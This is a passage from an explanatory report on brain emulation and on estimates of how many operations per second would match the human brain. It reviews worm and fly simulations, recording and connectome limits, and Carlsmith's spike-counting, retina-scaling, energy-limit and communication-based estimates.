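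Learning is even harder to capture. A connectome shows one brain at the moment of death, but not the rules by which its synapses would have changed. Maps of several animals help somewhat, but wiring varies between individuals. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Nobody yet knows how much of this variation a model has to reproduce.

Finally, modellers need recordings of living brains to set the values that anatomy cannot supply and to check the result. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to detect single spikes. In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons, but only twice a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes. In one human study, surgeons inserted fine probes into eight patients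 and recorded 596 neurons in total. They could follow about 100 at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, electrodes reach only tiny regions, and many of the best methods require genetic engineering.

Sparse recordings are also too limited to determine a model's settings, because many different settings can produce the same overall activity. A model may therefore match everything researchers have recorded and still work differently from the brain. The error would show up only when someone stimulated or silenced particular neurons, or tested the model in a situation its builders had not used to tune it.

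### How far worm and fly models have come

In small animals, researchers can replace much of the guesswork with data, and the models do more. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. It divides each neuron into many small compartments and includes 14 types of ion channel. The neurons control a simulated body with 96 muscles and receive input from the body's surroundings. The model worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

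The simulated worm does little else. A real worm also learns to seek smells that it associates with food, searches systematically when food runs out, and sleeps. The team checked only five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned the rest to groups with similar functions. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included its neuropeptides by September 2025, although these influence many of its behaviours.

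Another group trained artificial neural networks to predict the activity of the worm's neurons from recordings of 284 animals, without modeling the biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Judging by how the errors shrank as the researchers added data, accurate predictions for about two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The fruit fly has a much larger brain, and researchers have mapped all of its wiring. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu also co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The simulation used the same simple type of neuron as K's network, and the team fitted only one number, which set how strongly every synapse acted. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would activate a neuron that helps extend its feeding tube.

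They then used the model to predict the effects of stimulating or silencing other neurons, and compared the predictions with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases, and it showed that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The tests covered the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already knew well. Even so, they were far more demanding than any test CerebroSim or the Digital Brain has passed, though each of those has about 675,000 times as many neurons as the fly model.

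A model of the fly's visual system supports the view that the real wiring matters. Researchers used the known connections of about 45,000 neurons and trained the remaining values so that the network could detect motion. The simulated neurons responded to movement much as real ones do. When the researchers disrupted the wiring, or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit, the model performed much worse.

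Shiu's model is silent until someone stimulates it, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out electrical synapses, treats neuromodulators as ordinary excitatory signals, does not learn and has no body. Other teams have built detailed simulated fly bodies that walk, groom and fly. One of these, NeuroMechFly, follows scent trails around obstacles and has used the visual model to follow another fly. But artificial networks or simple controllers produce most of the movement, not a copy of the fly's whole brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field, nobody had simulated a full fly brain with natural background activity, let alone one that could court a mate or remember losing a fight.

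### Would complete data be enough?

Suppose researchers did have every connection and every recording. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would then explain how a system works. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles, which engineers already understood. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors and treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as its behaviours.

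They disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing some of them stopped *Donkey Kong* while the other games still ran, but those transistors performed basic steps that were not specific to *Donkey Kong*. The researchers also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. They found plenty of structure in the data, but it did not reveal how the chip processes information.

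This makes it less likely that anyone could work out the brain's program from recordings and write it down. It counts less clearly against brain emulation, because the simulated chip did run the games. Enthusiasts had built the simulation by photographing a real chip and tracing its wiring, and they knew the rule by which a transistor switches. With the complete wiring and the right rule for each part, they could reproduce the chip's behaviour without first explaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach assumes the same is true of brains.

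A simulation built from a map of connections is much more likely to fail for a brain than for a chip. Transistors on a chip follow a simple rule that engineers designed, whereas neurons come in many types and follow rules that neuroscientists have yet to work out. Researchers will need both larger maps and experiments that intervene in living brains to find those rules and decide which molecular details a model can leave out.

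### The case for starting small

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that researchers should take a few worms, fish or flies and, in each animal, record neural activity during behavior, stimulate the neurons one by one, and then map the wiring and molecules. From the combined data they could learn how a neuron's structure determines its function, and they would then apply this to mammals. Mapping a mammal's brain is slow and expensive but physically possible, because dead tissue can be stored for years. No foreseeable method could fully record the brain's activity.

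Some evidence supports this argument. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. For flies, the time people spend checking each neuron dropped from 11 hours to 19 minutes within a few years. Neural recordings can now capture about a hundred times as much data per second as in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the slow progress to date may partly reflect a lack of effort.

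Costs would still have to fall a long way. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. It is also unclear how much researchers can learn about large animals from small ones. Many of the worm's neurons do not fire spikes, and the fly's brain has a very different layout from a mammal's. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

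The zebrafish larva, a vertebrate with about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, will provide an early test of whether a wiring map helps predict brain activity. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 of those neurons in a single fish for two hours. So far, models trained on that recording alone predict the next moment reasonably well but do worse further ahead, and adding data from two other fish did not help. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome, or wiring map, of the same fish within about a year. If the map does not improve the predictions even in this fish, it will be hard to argue that wiring maps could stand in for recordings in a human brain.

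## How many operations per second would match the brain?

Nobody yet knows which of the brain's details a model has to include, so researchers have only indirect estimates of how many operations a complete model would need. For the 2020 study, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods: counting the signals that neurons exchange, scaling up from a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, calculating how many operations the brain's energy supply would allow, and comparing how fast brains and computers move information.

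Carlsmith tried to estimate a speed that would be enough to match the brain, given the right software and plenty of memory. A lower speed may also be enough. If the old bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for a new one, but a better design might use fewer. The study's main estimates run from 10<sup>12</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, a factor of seven billion.

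### Counting spikes at synapses

The most common method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith assumes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second. That gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic events every second. At one operation per event, a computer would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

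One operation may be enough for each spike that reaches a synapse, because a program can represent the spike's effect by adding the synaptic weight to a running total. It does not have to multiply, since a spike either arrives or does not. The addition can also be imprecise. Published estimates of what a synapse stores range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, while a standard floating-point number takes 32. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

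Real synapses are more complicated because the channels that a spike opens take time to close, and the timing can affect whether the receiving neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations per spike for this alone. Carlsmith uses 100 as a high figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's estimate and leave some margin, which raises the top of the range to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The arithmetic in the K computer's simulation, scaled up to a whole brain, falls within this range.

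The result depends even more on how often a program updates each synapse. Carlsmith assumes that a synapse requires no computation until a spike arrives. In some estimates, the program instead updates every synapse at every time step, usually a thousand or more times a second. The table shows how these choices change the total.

| Synapses | Updates per synapse per second | Operations per update | FLOP/s |
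|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 | 1 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 100 | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 | 100 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,000 (every millisecond) | 1 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,000 (every millisecond) | 100 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

Constant updating is not always necessary. IBM's 2009 simulation updated its neurons at every time step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. However, if something important happens inside a synapse between spikes, the lower rows of the table become more realistic.

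### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show average rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could miss them.

The brain's energy supply provides a separate check. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated from the energy used by each spike that the human cortex could support an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 if all the assumptions favored low energy use per spike. At 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. The neurons in the K simulation fired about 4.5 times a second, which a real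 cortex could not sustain.

Many older estimates assumed much higher firing rates. In 1998 Nick Bostrom multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. With one signal a second, the same calculation gives about 10<sup>15</sup>. The physicist Max Tegmark reached the same figure in 2017 by assuming one spike a second and 10,000 synapses per neuron.

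Carlsmith found that published estimates of this kind range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, mostly because they are based on different synapse counts and firing rates. Nearly all of them use the same method, so their rough agreement is not much evidence that the method is right.

### Deciding when to fire

A full count also has to include the operations needed to simulate how each neuron combines its inputs and either fires or does not. These can require about as many operations per second as the synapses do, even though the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. This is because a typical synapse receives a spike only about once a second, while a program may have to check every millisecond whether a neuron has reached its threshold.

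Neuroscientists have many models of this process. One of the best known, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, uses equations for the flow of charged atoms through different channels in the cell's membrane. According to Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 figures, simulating one neuron with this model takes 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million per second. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, that comes to about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Izhikevich's own model can produce many of the same firing patterns with 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain.

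Simple models have had some success in predicting when real neurons fire. In one test, researchers injected a randomly varying current into living neurons. An integrate-and-fire model with an adjustable threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, and 82% of those of an inhibitory cell. But the neurons were in a dish, and many such experiments inject the current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

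Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than the task requires, and the study uses the model's 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s as a high estimate for firing decisions.

### What dendrites might add

Besides passing signals along, dendrites can combine inputs in ways other than simple addition and produce their own spikes. One set of recordings from living animals showed five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body.

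Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why processing in the dendrites might not add much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding each one takes one operation, and turning the total into an output takes ten, for 1,010 operations. Now suppose the inputs arrive on ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the result before passing it to the cell body. This takes 1,120 operations, about 11% more. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of these extra transformations cannot exceed the number of inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of 11 at most.

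The argument is weaker if synapses need no computation between spikes. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike a second gets about one spike per millisecond, which takes one addition to process. If the program also has to update 100 branches every millisecond, the branches need at least 100 times as much computation as the synapses. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann also doubted that treating dendrites as small networks captures what they do.

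### The network that imitates one neuron

A 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues points to a much higher figure. The researchers took a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex, fed random signals into its synapses, and trained an artificial neural network to predict the simulated neuron's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to do this accurately. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage.

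Carlsmith calculated how much computation this network needs. For each millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers need another 3.4 million of each. The total is about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons.

Most of the complexity came from the NMDA receptor, which responds to both a neurotransmitter and the voltage around it. When the researchers removed its effects from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the neuron.

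The table compares the computation this network needs with that of simpler and more detailed neuron models. The top row is the unit common in artificial neural networks, which sums its inputs, then outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The bottom row is a very rough figure for the kind of detailed model that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated.

| Representation of a neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons |
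|---|---|---|
| Artificial network unit | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich model | 13 per millisecond | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> per millisecond | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Detailed model with many compartments | 10<sup>10</sup> per millisecond | 10<sup>24</sup> |

The seven-layer network is probably not a good measure of what a neuron computes. It imitated another computer model, not a living cell. Beniaguev and colleagues describe its size as an upper limit, because a more thorough search might find a smaller network that performs as well. They also tried to match the exact voltage and the timing of individual spikes, which may be more precision than the brain needs.

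A system can be hard to predict without being able to do much computation itself. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but nobody could use a hurricane to run a supercomputer's programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to teach a single living pyramidal neuron a task that their network could perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that it would work.

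### Learning and slower signals

The computation needed for learning is also hard to estimate because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. A simple rule that changes a synapse according to the activity on both sides takes perhaps three to five operations per update. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which calculates how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. This roughly doubles the computation for each example. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps new memories form without erasing old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that it needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse.

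Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning, which keeps the total within 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Energy use weakly supports this limit. Lennie estimates that ordinary signalling takes more than half of the energy in the neocortex, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, learning would less than double the total. But a process that uses little energy can still take many operations to simulate. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which are much more numerous than its synapses.

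The brain's other signals are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of neuropeptides. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if modeling a glial cell took as much computation as modeling a neuron, including glia would probably increase the total by less than a factor of two.

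Electrical synapses could be more of a problem because they pass current all the time, so a program might have to update them every millisecond. Those updates could outnumber the spikes arriving at chemical synapses unless electrical synapses are about a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith still adds no operations for them, mostly because neuroscientists tend to treat them as minor. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends heavily on what neuroscientists have chosen to study.

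### How the level of detail changes the answer

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimates the computing power needed to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. The lowest estimate is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, for a model that follows groups of neurons. A spiking network needs 10<sup>18</sup>. Including the cells' metabolism raises this to 10<sup>25</sup>, and tracking the states of their protein complexes raises it to 10<sup>27</sup>. The highest estimate is 10<sup>43</sup>, for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules.

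Participants in a 2007 workshop on brain emulation generally thought that the right level of detail lay between a spiking network and the metabolism. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. The estimates are also rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for a spiking network does not match the method that Sandberg and Bostrom use elsewhere. With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, ten operations per step and a thousand steps a second, that method should give 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

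Henry Markram's estimates show a similar spread. In 2012 the journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop reported Markram's figure of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the human brain. In a 2018 lecture, Markram gave a figure of about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s for a molecular-level simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues use an upper figure of four million operations per second for a mouse neuron. At that rate per neuron, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would require about 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

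Counting parts can also make a system look far more powerful than it is. Carlsmith tried the method on the V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. It has 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors, and its clock ticks about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip actually performs.

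The brain may contain similar slack. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity often varies along only about ten independent dimensions. This may be partly because single neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many to represent the same thing. A computer with reliable parts might not need the duplicates. Carlsmith thinks fewer than 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s could therefore be enough, though nobody has shown how to build such a model.

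### Scaling up from the retina

If a computer can already do the job of one part of the brain, researchers can estimate the computing power of the whole brain without counting the neural machinery in that part. They measure how many operations per second the computer needs for the job and multiply by the size of the whole brain relative to the part. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

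About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each retina to the brain. Moravec assumed that each one reports on edges or movement in a small patch of the visual field, ten times a second. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations:

1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second

Moravec estimated that the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina and rounded this up to 100,000. Multiplying the retina's calculation rate by this figure gives 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second for the whole brain.

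Estimates of how much bigger the brain is than the retina vary widely. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times heavier. Counting neurons gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and counting synapses gives 100,000 to a million. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the brain. Anders Sandberg preferred to compare neurons, while Moravec objected that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

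Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash does not appear, adjusts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

Newer models try to reproduce the retina's actual output. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict how nerve cells in a salamander's retina respond to natural images. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between the retina's own repeated responses. Batty and colleagues built a different kind of network for primate cells. Scaled up to a million fibres, these models would need 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Extrapolating to the whole brain suggests 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

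The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Moravec estimated the computation needed for a visual task, while the networks have to reproduce spike trains, which may include details that don't affect what a person sees. The scaling is also uncertain. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations to simulate one second of activity, whether it predicts one cell or a few. That works out to about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per cell in a typical experiment, but only 10<sup>7</sup> if the same network can predict 2,500 cells. Carlsmith used the lower figure without much confidence, and using the higher one would multiply the estimate by 200.

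### Scaling up from image recognition

Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. He compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. The network uses about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace would take 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

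To scale this up, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does the same work as the network and how much larger the network would have to be to perform as well as a person. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Suppose that 1% of its capacity goes to this kind of recognition, and that a fully human-level network would need 100 times as much computation:

10<sup>10</sup> × 100 ÷ (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain) = 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s

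Other estimates give totals from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, but Carlsmith says they are little more than guesses. The largest allowance for improving the network, a factor of 1,000, has no real basis. The choice of task also affects the total. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in a picture, uses 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2.

It may not make sense to ask what share of the visual cortex an image classifier replaces. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does more than classify images. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze.

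Artificial networks trained to recognise objects learn to detect edges and curves, much as neurons in the visual cortex do, and researchers have used them to predict about half of the explainable variation in those neurons' activity. These similarities make the comparison somewhat informative. The estimate would be well above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s only if the classifier did a tiny fraction of what 1% of the primary visual cortex does. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the range from counting spikes is not far too low.

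The same method has produced lower totals when applied to other abilities. Eric Drexler compared a speech-recognition system that needed 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s with at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation system that needed 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, matched to 1% of the brain, gives 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Both estimates again assume what share of the brain the task uses, and a more efficient program would lower them without any change in the brain.

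### What the brain's energy allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps in a computation, so this power budget might limit how much the brain can compute.

The relevant limit is Landauer's principle, which concerns erasing information. To erase a bit, a computer takes something that could be in either of two states and forces it into one. This reduces the number of states the computer might be in. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the computer has to make up for the loss by releasing heat into its surroundings. The minimum energy is:

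E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At the brain's 310 kelvin, or 37°C, the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per bit. Dividing 20 joules a second by this gives about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second.

In 2016 Sandberg published a higher figure of 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, based on an energy of 1.3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per bit. That energy is too low for a brain at body temperature, and would be right at about 136 kelvin, or −137°C. The formula gives the same value at 310 kelvin if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which may explain the mistake. Correcting it lowers Sandberg's limit by slightly more than a factor of two.

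Converting erasures into FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. If each erased one bit, the limit would be 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits, which lowers the limit to about 10<sup>21</sup>. Current designs for digital multiplication erase about 500 bits per operation, which lowers it to about 10<sup>19</sup>.

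But the brain may not compute this way. In principle, a machine can perform any computation without erasing much, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. For example, it could multiply two numbers and keep one of them, so nothing is lost. A brain that worked like this could do more computation than its erasure limit suggests, and a conventional computer might then need more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s to match it.

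Most of the evidence suggests that the brain is far less efficient than that. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The brain's parts are large, warm and noisy, which makes reversible computing very difficult. Its cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the whole brain can use at most about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> of these molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. If so, 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

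These arguments depend on how wasteful neurons are, and hardly at all on Landauer's principle. They don't completely rule out a hidden, more efficient process. Protein assembly in cells comes within about a factor of ten of Landauer's limit, and Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought that some of the brain's computation might be close to reversible. Even so, Carlsmith considers it very unlikely that matching the brain would take more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

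### Comparing communication

A computer also has to move data between its parts. One measure of how well it does this is traversed edges per second, or TEPS. It comes from a test in which a computer searches a large random network of points by following the links, or edges, between them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this measure to the brain by treating neurons as points, synapses as links and each synaptic event as one step along a link.

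This gave about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS for the brain. AI Impacts then found that eight leading supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio of computing to communication, it would perform about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

The TEPS method is less independent of the other methods than it looks. Its figure for the brain is AI Impacts' estimate of synaptic events per second, so the method multiplies synaptic events by 500 to 600 operations each. That ratio comes from the design of eight supercomputers and has no basis in what a synapse does. The brain evolved under different constraints and could easily have a different ratio.

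Christiano compared how fast the brain and a single V100 chip move data, and roughly estimated that the brain moves 10<sup>11</sup> bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10<sup>9</sup> over long distances. The chip reads and writes its memory at 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second and exchanges 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> with other chips. Because the chip is faster at both short and long range, the brain's computing power might be no more than the chip's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

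A comparison based on memory gives the opposite result. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together perform 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check the communication figures closely and gives them little weight.

### Carlsmith's judgement and those who disagree

Carlsmith gives the most weight to counting spikes. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the study, Carlsmith (2020) finds the reasons to go below the range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s more convincing than the reasons to go above it. Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed.

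The K computer had passed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by 2011, but 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is about 450 times the speed of LineShine. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> is right, arithmetic speed stopped being an obstacle years ago.

The experts Carlsmith consulted did not agree on a figure. Anthony Zador thought integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, would capture what a neuron contributes. Blake Richards thought it reasonable to allow roughly one operation per spike and about ten times as much for learning. Both views are well within Carlsmith's range.

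Others thought the brain could be doing much more. Eric Jonas, who tested neuroscience methods on a microprocessor with Kording, said a neuron with active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as one that simply adds its inputs. Kording argued that neurons are very non-linear and that learning probably involves many factors spread across the cell. Erik De Schutter pointed out that evolution tends to add complexity rather than remove it. Stephen Larson, who worked on simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, doubted that very simple neuron models would be enough and preferred to plan for the worst case.

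Counting expert opinions would not settle the question. Carlsmith warns that the choice of experts probably favoured lower estimates, and several of those experts said that views on this question, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling or the tradition in which a scientist trained. Some scientists start with a simple model and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before they drop any of it. Because there is so little evidence about what most brain circuits do, the estimate can depend on where a scientist starts.

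Researchers still use Carlsmith's central figure, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* did in 2026, but they have not yet settled which biological details a model needs.

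## Is there a single figure for the brain's computing power?

Two researchers could agree on how many synapses the brain has, how often its neurons fire and which details of a neuron matter, and still give different figures for the brain's computing power, because "equivalent to the brain" has several meanings. Carlsmith distinguishes four and finds problems with all of them. Carlsmith therefore presents 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s only as probably enough to match the brain, not as the brain's equivalent.

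### How many bricks equal a steel bridge?

Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. People can build bridges from bricks, but the question has no answer until someone explains what they want to know. They might mean any of several numbers, which could all be very different: the fewest bricks that could carry the same traffic, the number in a brick copy of the steel design, the number that local builders would need given their skills, or the number that weighs as much as the steel.

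The simplest meaning of "the brain's computing power" is the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. Studying the brain can show how much is enough, but not the minimum. Paul Christiano expected the difference to be small for at least some tasks, because he thought the brain's methods for them were close to the most efficient possible and used most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

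A stricter meaning requires the machine to do the tasks in a brain-like way, so someone has to decide how brain-like it must be. A model of groups of neurons and a model of single molecules both resemble a brain in some respect, but Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power they need differ by a factor of 10<sup>28</sup>. A natural rule would be to include only the details that affect what the brain can do, but this would make performance the only standard and leave little reason to insist on a brain-like method.

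Engineers may care more about the computing power needed by a system they could find through training or design, since an efficient program is no use if nobody can discover it. This figure depends on training methods, budgets and skill as well as on the brain, so it could fall from one year to the next.

Finally, people may want a rating like the one a manufacturer gives a computer, which counts the arithmetic it can do with all its circuits busy. Taken literally, this gives an absurdly low figure, because a person doing long division manages less than one operation per second. Counting spikes or synaptic events instead requires deciding how many arithmetic operations each one counts as. Carlsmith argues that such analogies with computers either reduce to questions about tasks and brain-likeness or raise new problems.

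In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo compares the brain's speed with a computer's. A personal computer can do about 10 billion additions a second, while a neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, so the brain's basic operations are 10 million times slower. Yet a tennis player can return a 160-mile-an-hour serve within a few hundred milliseconds, so the speed of a single neuron is a poor guide to what the whole brain can do. Luo's explanation is that the brain does a huge number of things at once. A typical neuron receives signals from about 1,000 others and sends signals to as many, whereas a transistor has only three connections.

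### Which of a computer's speeds?

A computer does not have a single speed either. The supercomputer LineShine has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops, according to TOP500 (2026). It sustains 80% of that on the benchmark used for the ranking, but less than 1% on HPCG, which depends more on moving data.

The choice of benchmark also changes how machines compare. Fugaku, the successor to the K computer, is a fifth as fast as LineShine on the main benchmark but 73% as fast on HPCG. Simulations of spiking networks are more like HPCG than the main benchmark.

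Precision makes an even bigger difference. The main benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, but a chip can process many more of them per second because each takes fewer transistors and less data. AI systems work well at low precision, so chip makers design for it. The table compares the peak speeds NVIDIA lists for Rubin, its current AI chip, with Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

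| Arithmetic | Rubin's peak FLOP/s | Multiple of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.033 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.13 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 17.5 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 35 |
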